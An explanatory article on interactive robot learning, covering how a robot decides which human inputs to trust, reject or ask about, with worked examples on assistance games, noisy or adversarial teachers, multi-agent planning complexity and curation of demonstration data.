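# How a learning robot decides which human inputs to use, which to reject and when to ask

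## What does a robot have to decide when people teach it?

Interactive robot learning is the branch of robotics in which a robot learns or improves a skill by interacting with people while it works. Engineers still program and train the robot beforehand, but they cannot foresee every kitchen, ward or warehouse, or what the people there prefer, so the robot has to learn the rest from those people. A teacher here is anyone whose behaviour or words the robot may learn from, even if they don't mean to teach. Teachers show the robot a task, push its arm aside, tell it what to do, press the stop button or answer its questions. Some of this input is good evidence about what the robot ought to do, some is worthless, and some would make the robot perform worse.

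A robot that learns from people must repeatedly decide which inputs to learn from, which to disregard, and when and whom to ask for more. We can state these decisions exactly with a small household example.

### A mug on the counter

A household robot finds a hand-rinsed mug on the kitchen counter. Some households consider a rinsed mug clean and want it in the cupboard, while others still want it in the dishwasher. The right choice earns a reward of +10 and the wrong one −10. From what it has observed so far, the robot estimates a probability of 0.7 that this household wants the mug in the dishwasher. If it acts at once, choosing the dishwasher has an expected reward of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = +4, and choosing the cupboard has an expected reward of −4.

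Now somebody walks past and says "cupboard". The robot can use the remark, which may change where the mug goes, reject it and carry on, or interrupt this person or another to ask a question. Whether the interruption is justified depends on the value of information, which is the expected gain in reward from hearing an answer before acting.

The robot doesn't know what the household wants, and a better camera would not tell it. *Pack It My Way* (2026), a study of robots that pack objects to a user's taste, makes the general point that human feedback lets robots learn objectives they cannot infer from the physical scene alone. The numbers +10 and −10 form a very small reward function, a numerical description of what the robot should achieve. The robot has two possible reward functions, one favouring each place. The probabilities it assigns them, 0.7 and 0.3, are its belief, a probability distribution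 over what it does not know.

A standard model for such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It lists the possible situations, the robot's actions, the chance that each action leads from one situation to another, the reward for each action, and the observations the robot may receive. "Partially observable" means that the robot never sees part of the situation directly. Here that part is the household's wish, and perhaps also how reliable the speaker is. Asking is another action. It doesn't move a mug and slightly reduces the reward, but it produces an observation. Solving a POMDP means finding a rule that picks an action for every belief the robot could hold about the situation, based on both the reward and what the action will reveal. Assistance games add a second decision-maker, the human, who shares the robot's reward function but is the only one who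 knows it.

### What people give a robot to learn from

Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, an overview that grew out of three workshops, sort deliberate teaching into demonstration, correction, evaluation and ranking, and note that natural language can carry any of them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, cast the net wider. They treat every human act as a choice from a set of options, including acts that nobody intended as a lesson, and they locate the information in the options the person passed over. Applied to the mug, the two accounts give roughly this:

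| Input | In the kitchen | What it can reveal | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Someone loads the mug while the robot watches | A complete way to do the task, better than the other ways open to that person | Covers few situations; needs a teacher who can do the task |
| Correction | Someone pushes the arm away from the cupboard | The altered motion beats the planned one | Needs a teacher who spots the error; leaves the rest of the task open |
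| Comparison or ranking | Someone picks the better of two recorded attempts | Which attempt is better | Both may be bad |
| Evaluation | "Good" or "bad" once the mug has landed | How the result compares with what the person expected | No hint of what to do instead |
| Instruction | "Don't leave it on the counter" | A set of acceptable outcomes | A literal reading admits absurd ones |
| Switching off | Someone hits the stop button in mid-reach | Standing still beats what was coming | No hint of which part was wrong |
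| State of the room | Other rinsed mugs stand in the cupboard | What people chose earlier | May reflect accident or old habits |

The instruction row shows why the options a person didn't choose matter. Dropping the mug in the bin would also get it off the counter, but a person who wanted that would have said so. A robot that considers what else the speaker could have said will therefore rule out the bin.

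The inputs also differ in how much information they give the robot. A comparison rules out the reward functions under which the rejected attempt would have been better. A demonstration usually rules out more, because it is implicitly compared with every other motion the person could have made. When Jeon and colleagues let a simulated robot choose which type of input to request, it learned most from demonstrations at the start, while comparisons were better for fine-tuning later. Richer input requires more from the teacher, though. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, distinguishes feedback on how to improve from feedback on how well the robot did, and notes that the first kind, which is more direct, increases the reliance on human supervision.

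A robot also has to decide what a teacher's silence means. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 lay people videos of two learning robots, a cleaner and an arm pushing a box of medication, and asked them to describe in their own words how they would help. Without prompting, participants gave 204 answers that included evaluation, corrective advice, demonstration, information about the task and deliberate withholding of input. Some held back because the robot seemed to have mastered the task, others to let it explore, and one because "I have reached the end of my wisdom". A robot that treats every silence as approval would badly misread that last participant. Because participants only watched videos, the study shows what people would like to do as teachers, which may differ from what they do with a live robot.

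### Copying the teacher or working out the goal

Given some demonstrations, a robot can learn in two rather different ways. The direct one is imitation. Losey, in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, writes the robot's policy as a function π that maps the current situation x to an action π(x). The simplest form of imitation, behaviour cloning, adjusts π until it minimises

Σ ‖u − π(x)‖²,

the summed squared distance between the action u that the teacher took in each recorded situation and the action that the policy would take there.

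This is fast and often works, but it can fail in odd ways. Suppose the robot has seen ten rinsed mugs in the same spot, seven of which went into the dishwasher and three into a cupboard one metre to the right. If the policy can output only one position and is trained to minimise squared error, it outputs the average, and the robot lets go of the mug 30 centimetres to the right of the dishwasher, above the floor. Policies that output a spread of actions avoid this, but they still reproduce the three cupboard trips, whether or not those were mistakes. Losey also stresses that the robot will meet situations outside its examples, and that small deviations can lead it to places where the policy has no basis for choosing an action.

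The other way is to infer the reward function from what people do and then plan for it. If the dishwasher is running, a robot that imitates has no example to follow, but one that has inferred "this household wants rinsed mugs machine-washed" can set the mug aside for the next load. It can also allow for the teacher's errors by treating three cupboard trips as three probable mistakes. However, exact inference over many candidate reward functions is often computationally infeasible, and the method depends heavily on assumptions about how people choose.

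### A model of a fallible teacher

The usual assumption is the Boltzmann model, which psychologists and economists used before roboticists did. For two options i and j with rewards U(i) and U(j), the probability that a person picks i is

P(i over j) = exp(βU(i)) / (exp(βU(i)) + exp(βU(j))).

The rationality parameter β measures how strongly a person's choices follow the reward. At β = 0, the person chooses between two options at random, and as β grows, they become nearly certain to choose the better one.

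Suppose a person knows that this household wants the mug in the dishwasher, so U is 10 for the dishwasher and −10 for the cupboard. If β is 0.02, the probability that they answer "dishwasher" is exp(0.2) / (exp(0.2) + exp(−0.2)), or 0.60. If β is 0.2, the probability is 0.98. A person who answers this question correctly nine times in ten has a β of about 0.11.

The probabilities depend only on the gap between the rewards. If the upper rack is worth 10 and the lower rack 9, the careful person with β = 0.2 picks the better rack just 55% of the time. Under this model, even good teachers look careless when little is at stake, and a robot should not rate them lower for it. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by showing that it is the maximum-entropy distribution (the one that assumes least) for a person whose reward is, on average, within a fixed margin of the best. A wider margin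 means a lower β. As long as β is zero or more, the better option always gets at least half the probability, so the formula cannot describe a person who reliably picks the worse one.

The robot then uses Bayes' rule with the choice model to update its beliefs. The update is easiest to follow in odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its opposite. When a person with accuracy q gives an answer, the robot multiplies the odds of that answer by q/(1 − q). Suppose its odds for "cupboard" start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. If a 90%-accurate person says "cupboard", the robot multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which raises them to 3.86. Its belief in "dishwasher" drops from 0.70 to about 0.21, so it puts the mug in the cupboard.

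If the speaker is 60% accurate, the factor is only 1.5. The probability of "dishwasher" falls to 0.61, and the robot still puts the mug there. With these numbers, one remark can overturn the robot's plan only if the speaker is more than 70% accurate. The robot can therefore reject a remark without deleting it, by giving it its proper weight and still acting against it.

The robot needs a good estimate of q, the speaker's accuracy. If it treats a 60%-accurate speaker as 90% accurate, it switches to the cupboard when the dishwasher is still the better choice, and its expected reward is −2.2 instead of +2.2. The robot can combine several inputs by multiplying their likelihoods, provided that each input depends on the true reward and not on the others. Two independent 90%-accurate speakers who both say "cupboard" lower the probability of "dishwasher" to 0.03. If the second speaker was only repeating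 the first, the probability should stay at 0.21.

### Five reasons why an input may not help

A single accuracy figure lumps together quite different ways for an answer to go wrong, and they call for different responses.

The simplest kind of human error is random noise. A person might glance at the wrong mug, mishear the question or press the wrong button. These mistakes have no pattern, so they average out as the robot collects more answers, and the Boltzmann model describes them reasonably well.

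Lack of skill is harder to correct. A teacher may know where the mug belongs but repeatedly steer the arm into the plate rack, and a robot that averages ten such demonstrations will learn to hit the rack too. The problem grows with the size of the data because, as *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out, the systems behind large robot datasets rely on many teachers of varying proficiency. Losey adds that human examples are often worse than the behaviour the teacher wants the robot to learn, so the robot has to infer the teacher's aim instead of just copying the motion.

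Sometimes the teacher is right and the robot misunderstands. Suppose a mug has a gold rim that a dishwasher would strip, but the robot's reward function has no term for rims. If the teacher says "cupboard" for this mug and "dishwasher" for a plain one, the robot treats the answers as contradictory and lowers β, its estimate of the teacher's reliability, even though the teacher made no error. The robot's model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters can represent what the teacher wants. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. Baraka and colleagues list distinguishing poor teaching from an imperfect model of the user as one of the field's open problems.

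The people teaching a robot may also have different interests. Suppose the flatmate whose turn it is to empty the dishwasher says "cupboard". His answer is accurate if it reports what he wants, but slightly dishonest if it reports what the household wants. He isn't trying to make the robot fail. More answers from him won't settle where the +10 belongs, because someone must first decide whose wishes count.

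A malicious person, by contrast, wants the robot to learn or do the wrong thing. If the robot knows that someone lies nine times in ten, that person's answers are as informative as those of an honest person who is right nine times in ten. When that liar says "cupboard", the robot should raise its probability for "dishwasher" from 0.70 to 0.95. Someone who tells the truth until it matters is much harder to handle. Baraka and colleagues argue that robots need some safety "ground truth" because of bad actors, meaning checks that block a dangerous action no matter who asks for it.

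All five can produce the same word, "cupboard". The robot cannot tell them apart from one remark, so it needs the speaker's record, other people's answers or a follow-up question.

### Teachers who come and go

Many learning algorithms avoid these problems by assuming a competent teacher who is always available. DAgger, an early method for learning from an expert during training, needs that expert to supply the right action for every situation the robot gets into. The survey of interactive imitation learning notes that this is too much work for a person, and that the expert was usually another algorithm. A later variant, HG-DAgger, lets a human decide when to take over, but someone still has to stand by and watch. Expertise is also scarce. According to Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, adapting a general-purpose robot model usually takes hundreds of high-quality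 demonstrations per task, typically given by remote control, which everyday users cannot provide. Comparisons and ratings are easier for these users to give, but each carries little information, so the robot needs many more.

In *SAIL*, Short, Allevato and Thomaz tested a robot that had no dedicated teacher. They placed the one-armed robot behind a table in the atrium of a public building, with no handler or instructional material beside it. It picked up a block, dropped it in a bowl and tipped it out again. When somebody approached, the robot asked aloud for help and explained that they should press a green button after a successful action or a red one after a failure. Over six sessions of 45 minutes to an hour, the robot performed 496 actions and collected labels for 163 of them (32.9%), about one every two minutes. In the pilot sessions, most people left after one or two steps of the task.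 Some participants moved the objects out of the robot's reach or tried to put them in its gripper.

The labels helped because the robot's sensor readings separated the actions people had marked as successes from those they had marked as failures. But passers-by pressed "failure" for 42% of the actions they judged, compared with 5% for an expert in the laboratory. As in the earlier examples, we can't tell from these counts whether the robot did worse in the atrium or the public judged more harshly. People also tended to stay until the robot failed and then leave, so it often lost their help right after a failure.

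There is still little evidence of this kind. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) screened 199 records on robots that learn from human feedback and kept 20 that involved real participants and measured effects on both robot and human. Half of those were pilots with fewer than 25 people, and the larger studies did not recruit the groups the robots are meant for. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) observe that most tests of non-expert teaching took place in laboratories with a robotics experimenter present. They plan to have care providers teach a pair of robot arms in a real home over three visits, but have not yet reported results.

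A household robot has several teachers. Baraka and colleagues describe a hypothetical home where the robot asks the grandfather about cooking and the mother about cars. It has to work out who is around, who knows the subject and what to do when they disagree. It also has to consider how asking affects the feedback it gets. In a virtual-reality experiment on how close a robot should come to people, Coroiu and colleagues found that feedback participants volunteered was a better guide to how safe they felt than feedback the system requested.

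## Can one model cover using, rejecting and asking?

The assistance game is the best-known attempt to use a single model, instead of three separate rules, to derive when a robot should use an input, reject it or ask for another. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between one human and one robot who receive the same reward. The model explains well why a robot should learn from what people do and why it should ask. It explains much less about rejecting inputs, because both players have the same goal.

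### One reward, known to one player

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two faults in relying only on inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from behaviour. A robot that watches a person make coffee every morning and adopts the inferred reward function as its own will want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. The technique also assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from them, so it doesn't account for the person explaining a step or pointing out where the spare coffee is.

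Their game has these parts:

- S, the possible states of the world, such as where the mug is.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the two take those actions.
- Θ, a set of reward parameters θ, each standing for one thing the human might want.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward that both players receive.
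- P₀(s, θ), the starting probabilities, which both players know.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

At the start, chance picks a state and a θ. The human sees θ and the robot doesn't. At every step both see the state, choose an action, receive the same reward and see what the other did. The human's policy can depend on θ and on everything that has happened so far, the robot's only on what has happened. The best pair of policies maximises the expected value of

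Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ).

In the mug example, Θ has two members, "dishwasher" and "cupboard", and saying a word is one of the human's actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot needs to remember very little.

### Why teaching pays

The human teaches and the robot learns because doing so raises their shared reward, which has no separate term for teaching or learning. The same paper illustrates this with a human and a robot making office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

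Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples. A robot that expects such experts concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples.

| Human makes | Worth | Robot's estimate of θ | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 0.5 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

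The human gives up 0.02 points on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). The robot watching her also benefits, because it gets the same points.

Most of the gain comes from the robot watching the human at all. Averaged over every θ, the total is 51.5 if the robot ignores the human, 69.0 if it learns from an expert who ignores it, and 69.3 if she deliberately teaches it. Teaching matters in the close cases here, but it can matter more when the robot has more to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a human steering a robot across a grid, using 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The expert demonstrator went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. When the demonstrator instead chose a route to teach the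 robot, the robot estimated the reward better on all three measures. The human in this experiment was a program, so the experiment shows what a good teacher would do, but not whether people do it.

Designers of robots that learn from demonstrations should therefore expect practised users to exaggerate. If a robot mistakes an exaggerated demonstration for a sincere attempt at the task, it will draw the wrong conclusion.

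### Why the robot asks

If the human's policy is held fixed, the human becomes part of the robot's environment, and the problem becomes a single-agent POMDP in which θ is the hidden part. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits this result to a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues. The robot can then weigh a question against its other actions. Putting the mug in the dishwasher at once was worth +4. If the owner always answers correctly, the robot expects +10 after hearing from her, so it asks whenever the interruption reduces the reward by less than 6. The programmer doesn't have to write a rule such as "ask when unsure", but still has to include the question in the list of actions and supply a model of how people answer.

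Traditional reward learning infers the reward function first and plans afterwards, whereas an assistant can do both at once. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomato) and cannot tell the robot which. Because both meals need meat, the robot loses nothing by preparing the meat first and watching what she does. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), Shah and colleagues showed that such an assistant can satisfy human preferences better than traditional reward learning. Researchers have since applied the same reasoning to a human who can switch the robot off (the off-switch game)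 and to a robot choosing which of several people to ask (the hidden utility bandit).

The kitchen example also shows how the theory can fail. Under one sensible code, the human starts with tomato if she wants soup and with bread if she wants a sandwich. A robot that knows the code reads bread as "sandwich", although soup needs bread too. If she wants soup but doesn't know the code and starts with bread, the robot adds a second slice and spoils the soup. The optimal pair of policies requires the human and robot to have agreed on their code before she knew what she wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "clearly infeasible in reality" and leave open how two independent players would arrive at a code.

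### No place for a saboteur

The game cannot represent an adversarial teacher because both players receive the same reward. Suppose a household's θ is 0.9, a strong preference for paperclips, and a hostile visitor takes the human's turn and makes two staples. The robot has no other explanation for the staples, so it infers that θ is low and makes 90 staples. These are worth 9 to the household, whereas paperclips would have been worth 81. If the visitor made more staples, the robot would become more certain that θ is low.

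Adding the visitor's aims to Θ makes things worse, because Θ lists what the human might want and the robot's task is to deliver what the human wants. If the robot correctly inferred that the visitor wanted to flood the kitchen, it would help. The game has no step for deciding whose reward counts, so someone must decide that before play begins.

The model handles honest people who make mistakes better. Malik and colleagues replaced the perfectly rational human with one who follows the Boltzmann model. The values in their formula account for what the robot will do next, so even an error-prone human chooses with the robot in mind. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the human knows θ from the start. Its human finds out what she likes by trying things while the robot helps. In these versions the robot can give an input little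 weight, as it did with the 60%-accurate speaker, but it can only reject the input as noise, not as an attempt to mislead.

An older formulation can represent a teacher who lies. *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP* (Woodward and Wood, 2012) proposes that the robot treat its teacher as a separate agent with her own beliefs, including beliefs about the robot. In this interactive POMDP, the robot has beliefs about the task, about what the teacher believes about the task, about what she thinks the robot believes, and so on, until a simple model ends the chain at some level. Each agent has its own reward function, so their interests may differ.

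In the mug example, the robot might assign a 0.8 chance that a stranger is honest and right nine times in ten, and a 0.2 chance that the stranger is a liar who is right one time in ten. The stranger's expected accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. That is just above the 0.7 needed to change the robot's plan, so if the stranger says "cupboard", the robot still puts the mug there. If the chance of a liar rises to 0.3, the expected accuracy drops to 0.66 and the robot ignores the remark.

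Woodward and Wood assumed a teacher who is trying to instruct. They said the approach should extend to competition but didn't try it. They were more interested in conversation. If the robot believes the teacher has misheard its question, correcting her may be the most valuable thing it can do. It may also interrupt a lesson on something it already understands, or keep quiet because what she is saying is useful. Woodward and Wood expected this behaviour to follow from planning but had not yet shown it in a robot that learns from people.

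Woodward and Wood also gave their robot a different aim in early experiments, rewarding it for certainty about whatever it was learning (technically, for low entropy). Such a robot would ask about a mug it will never have to move, although in an assistance game the answer would have no value because it changes no action. Woodward and Wood list the right objective among their open questions, along with how many layers of belief to use. Computation limits the number of layers, because the work grows exponentially with that number and with how far ahead the robot plans. Even with one layer, if there are five possible robot actions and five possible replies at each step, looking ten steps ahead means considering 25¹⁰ sequences, or about 95 trillion.

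### SCHooL: many humans and many robots

The original game has one human and one robot. SCHooL (Scalable Collaborative Human–Robot Learning), a project at the University of California, Berkeley, that ran from 2017 to 2021, aimed to extend it to many humans and many robots. Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, who had helped to write the 2016 paper, led the project with Ken Goldberg.

The project's poster, by Goldberg, Abbeel and colleagues, in *SCHooL*, describes a cooperative game with n players in which only the humans observe the reward parameters. The robots learn those parameters by questioning the humans and by observing what other robots do. Meanwhile, the humans gradually learn to convey their intentions. The project had four research objectives:

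1. Work out the theory of the larger game, with several learners in several places.
2. Use deep learning to represent what robots see and what people want in a form that robots can share.
3. Break long tasks into subtasks, so that robots can plan further ahead and learn from fewer examples.
4. Build models through which robots share what each can do and what each thinks the humans intend.

A robot that learns from other robots asks fewer questions. But if one robot mistakenly puts the mug in the cupboard and three others copy it, a fifth may treat their actions as four independent pieces of evidence, even though three are copies of the first.

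The project chose to test its ideas on surface decluttering, in which a robot keeps a table or workbench clear by recognising objects, grasping them and putting them where they belong. In an example from the project's slides, *Scalable Collaborative Human–Robot Learning (SCHooL)*, a person teaches the robot by putting back something it should not have removed. Much of the work was on recognising and grasping objects. The team trained an object recogniser on 20,000 synthetic images and 200 real ones, and used 2.6 million data points from 1,000 scenes to adapt a grasping system to a mobile robot with a less precise gripper.

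SCHooL produced more than 30 papers, and its ideas went into a widely used AI textbook and a children's book. The main results listed on the poster by Goldberg and colleagues include new models of irrational human behaviour, a method that lets people control fleets of robots, and a way to extract the structure of tasks from depth images. The fleet study included 12 human participants. The project set out the larger problem clearly and made progress on parts of it, but the poster's main results do not include a solution of the n-player game or an experiment in which several robots learned one reward function from several people.

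### Why more players make planning so hard

The larger game is hard to solve because two or more agents share a goal but each act on their own observations. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013, first presented in 2000) proves that finding the best joint plan in this setting is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in exponential time, and "complete" means that this problem is as hard as any of them. No algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. By comparison, a single agent that sees everything can plan in polynomial time, and the exact methods for a POMDP take exponential time at worst.

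Planning for a team is harder because the agents don't share a belief. A lone robot can summarize everything it has seen in one probability distribution, its belief, and plan from that. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that a team generally has no such summary, so each agent needs an instruction for every sequence of observations it might receive. With two possible observations and two actions per step, a five-step plan contains 31 decision points. One agent therefore has 2³¹ possible plans, about two billion, and two agents have over four quintillion possible pairs of plans.

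Bernstein and colleagues proved the result with a tiling puzzle. Each of two agents sees one random square of a huge grid, but not the other agent's square, and names a tile for it. They lose a point if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't match, or if they saw the same square and named different tiles. The corner square also has a required tile. The agents can be sure of losing nothing only if they agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the entire grid, and deciding whether one exists is NEXP-complete.

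The two-player assistance game avoids this. Its only private information is θ, which the human sees at the start, and both players see everything that happens afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. Several robots in different rooms lose that advantage because each one's camera feed is private. They could recover much of it by sharing everything they see, if the network allowed. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem drops to NP-complete when no agent's actions affect what another sees or does, provided that their combined observations reveal the whole state. Robots in separate houses might come close to meeting these conditions, but two robots clearing the same table would not.

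These are worst-case results for exact solutions, so they don't rule out good approximate plans. A robot in a real kitchen will have to use an approximate plan.

### Making the game solvable

Even with two players, the 2016 POMDP was unwieldy. At each step, its solver had to choose a robot action and a rule for what the human would do under every possible θ. The number of options is |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ|, times |Aᴿ|. With four actions for each player and two recipes, the kitchen example has 4² × 4 = 64 options. With ten recipes, it has over four million. Malik and colleagues noticed that the solver already computes, while planning, how the robot will respond to each human action. It can therefore work out what a human with a given θ would do, instead of trying every rule. That leaves four options per step, however many recipes there are. Their exact solver ran several orders of magnitude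 faster.

In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A human wants a particular house, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. Their assistance game has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier studies had considered fewer than 20. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds a point, and each incorrect one subtracts a point.

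An assistant trained with PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning algorithm, built only 7% of the house, even after careful adjustment. Most of its blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. The new algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the human will do next, and a search procedure then simulates possible continuations and picks an action. Working with the same simulated human, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

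How well the assistant worked depended heavily on the simulated human it trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behavior with recordings of five real people. A model that approximates Boltzmann rationality was the worst at predicting what the people did, and it built far faster than they could. Pure imitation predicted well but built too slowly. The best assistants were trained with a hybrid that both imitates people and plans ahead. The Boltzmann formula is convenient for modeling one choice between two options, but it may be a poor guide to how people behave during a long task.

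Real players then built a house with different assistants and rated their helpfulness out of five. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Players also needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others.

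This is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can work with real people on a complex task, although the task was virtual and everyone was trying to cooperate. It is not evidence about asking, because the assistant could only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues expect that a language model trained in an assistance game would ask clarifying questions, but they have not tested this.

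The 2026 paper by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues addresses the problem of the missing code. A human and an assistant play many rounds, in which the human's preference may change from round to round, and the two have to learn to understand each other. The paper gives the first algorithms for this problem that provably run in polynomial time. With enough rounds, the pair's average reward reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the average shortfall from that 63% mark takes 16 times as many rounds, but only four times as many if the two agree on part of the code in advance.

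The guarantee depends on three conditions that would be hard to meet in a household. The assistant must see the reward after each round, but a robot that has put away a mug may never find out whether it chose correctly. The human must follow a learning algorithm. The sequence of preferences must also be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that what an assistant can learn is fundamentally limited if an opponent may choose each new preference in response to what has happened so far.

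## Which demonstrations should a robot learn from?

An assistance game assumes that a person is present while the robot works. But many robots learn much of their skill earlier, from recordings of people operating an arm by remote control, and there may be nobody to ask during that training. Deciding which inputs to use then becomes data curation, the choice of which recorded demonstrations to train on.

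### Why poor recordings do damage

In its general form, behaviour cloning minimises

−Σ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives the teacher's action a in situation s. Every recorded action counts the same. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* traces the trouble to the derivation of this formula, which calls for the actions the teacher meant to show. The robot has only the actions the teacher did show, so it learns each slip as part of the task.

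Large collections of demonstrations contain bad habits as well as occasional mistakes. RoboMimic, a standard benchmark of recorded robot tasks, includes demonstrations from six operators, two rated "better", two "okay" and two "worse". In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) mention another collection with 54 contributors and object that learning algorithms typically treat all contributors to such collections as equally skilled.

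Discarding failed demonstrations is not enough. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) stress in *CUPID* that a demonstration can complete the task and still make the trained robot worse. For example, sliding a recycling bin under a shelf works well until somebody fills the bin unevenly, but a robot that has mostly seen sliding will still slide the unevenly filled bin.

### Estimating who is good at what

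Beliaev and colleagues keep all the data but estimate each demonstrator's skill while training the policy. Their algorithm requires labels showing which recordings came from the same person, but nobody has to grade the demonstrators.

Skill can vary with the situation, since someone may be good at washing dishes and bad at vacuuming. The method describes each situation by a list of numbers f(s), one for each skill that it calls for, and each person i by a matching list ωᵢ. Multiplying the lists entry by entry, adding up and squeezing the result into the range from 0 to 1 gives the person's expertise ρᵢ(s). If there are |A| possible actions, the model says that person i takes action a with probability

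ρᵢ(s) π(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / |A|.

An expert with ρ = 1 follows the ideal policy, and someone with ρ = 0 acts at random. For continuous actions such as arm velocities, lower expertise widens the spread around the ideal action instead. Training then picks the policy, the skill lists and the situation lists that together make the recordings most likely, by minimising

−(1/|D|) Σᵢ Σ log[ρᵢ(s) π(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / |A|],

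where |D| is the number of recorded actions and the inner sum covers those of person i. Setting every ρ to 1 gives back ordinary behaviour cloning.

The mug example has two actions. If the dishwasher is always right, a person with ρ = 0.8 chooses it 90% of the time and a person with ρ = 0.2 chooses it 60% of the time. Suppose the half-trained policy still gives each place a probability of 0.5. The slope of the log-likelihood measures how strongly one more recording affects the policy. It is 2 under ordinary cloning, 1.6 for a recording by the first person and 0.4 for one by the second, so the skilled person's recording has four times the effect of the other's.

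The algorithm has no outside standard of skill. It rates people highly when a single policy explains their behaviour well, so it can take a mistake that most of them share for the right way to do the task. Some recordings also fit two explanations equally well. If everybody puts rinsed mugs in the dishwasher 90% of the time, they may all be slightly careless, or the household may want one mug in ten in the cupboard. Beliaev and colleagues proved that the algorithm can recover the true policy if it already knows which skills each situation requires and the situations overlap enough in those skills. With overlap, lowering somebody's rating in one situation also changes it in others, where the new rating may not fit the recordings. More demonstrators make the remaining ambiguous cases less likely.

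The method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, including simulated grid worlds, human-controlled robot tasks and chess endgames. The final reward rose by 7% on average and by up to 60%. The learned policy could outperform the best demonstrator because it combined different people's strengths. A later method, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024), applies the idea to inferring rewards. For each demonstrator, it learns a separate β and a network that accounts for that person's consistent departures from the shared goal.

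### Measuring what a demonstration does to the policy

A person's average skill says little about one particular recording. The direct way to value a recording would be to train the robot with and without it and compare the results, but for 300 demonstrations that means 300 extra training runs. An influence function estimates the difference from a single trained policy. The derivation takes four steps:

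1. Training finds parameters θ at which the average loss L has zero slope: ∇L(θ) = 0.
2. Give one demonstration z a small extra weight w. The new solution satisfies ∇L(θ) + w∇ℓ(z; θ) = 0, where ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on that demonstration.
3. Differentiate with respect to w at w = 0. This gives H · dθ/dw + ∇ℓ(z; θ) = 0, where the matrix H holds the second derivatives of L. Therefore dθ/dw = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z; θ).
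4. For any measure of performance f, the chain rule gives df/dw = −∇fᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(z; θ).

With n demonstrations, removing one amounts to setting w = −1/n.

The ten mugs from the first section provide a simple check of the formula. Seven were released at 0 cm and three at 100 cm, and the one-number policy θ is their average, 30 cm. If the loss on a recording u is ½(θ − u)², then H is 1 and the slope for a cupboard recording is 30 − 100 = −70. The formula predicts that removing one cupboard recording lowers θ by 7 cm, to 23 cm. Averaging the other nine recordings gives the exact value, 200/9, or about 22.2 cm.

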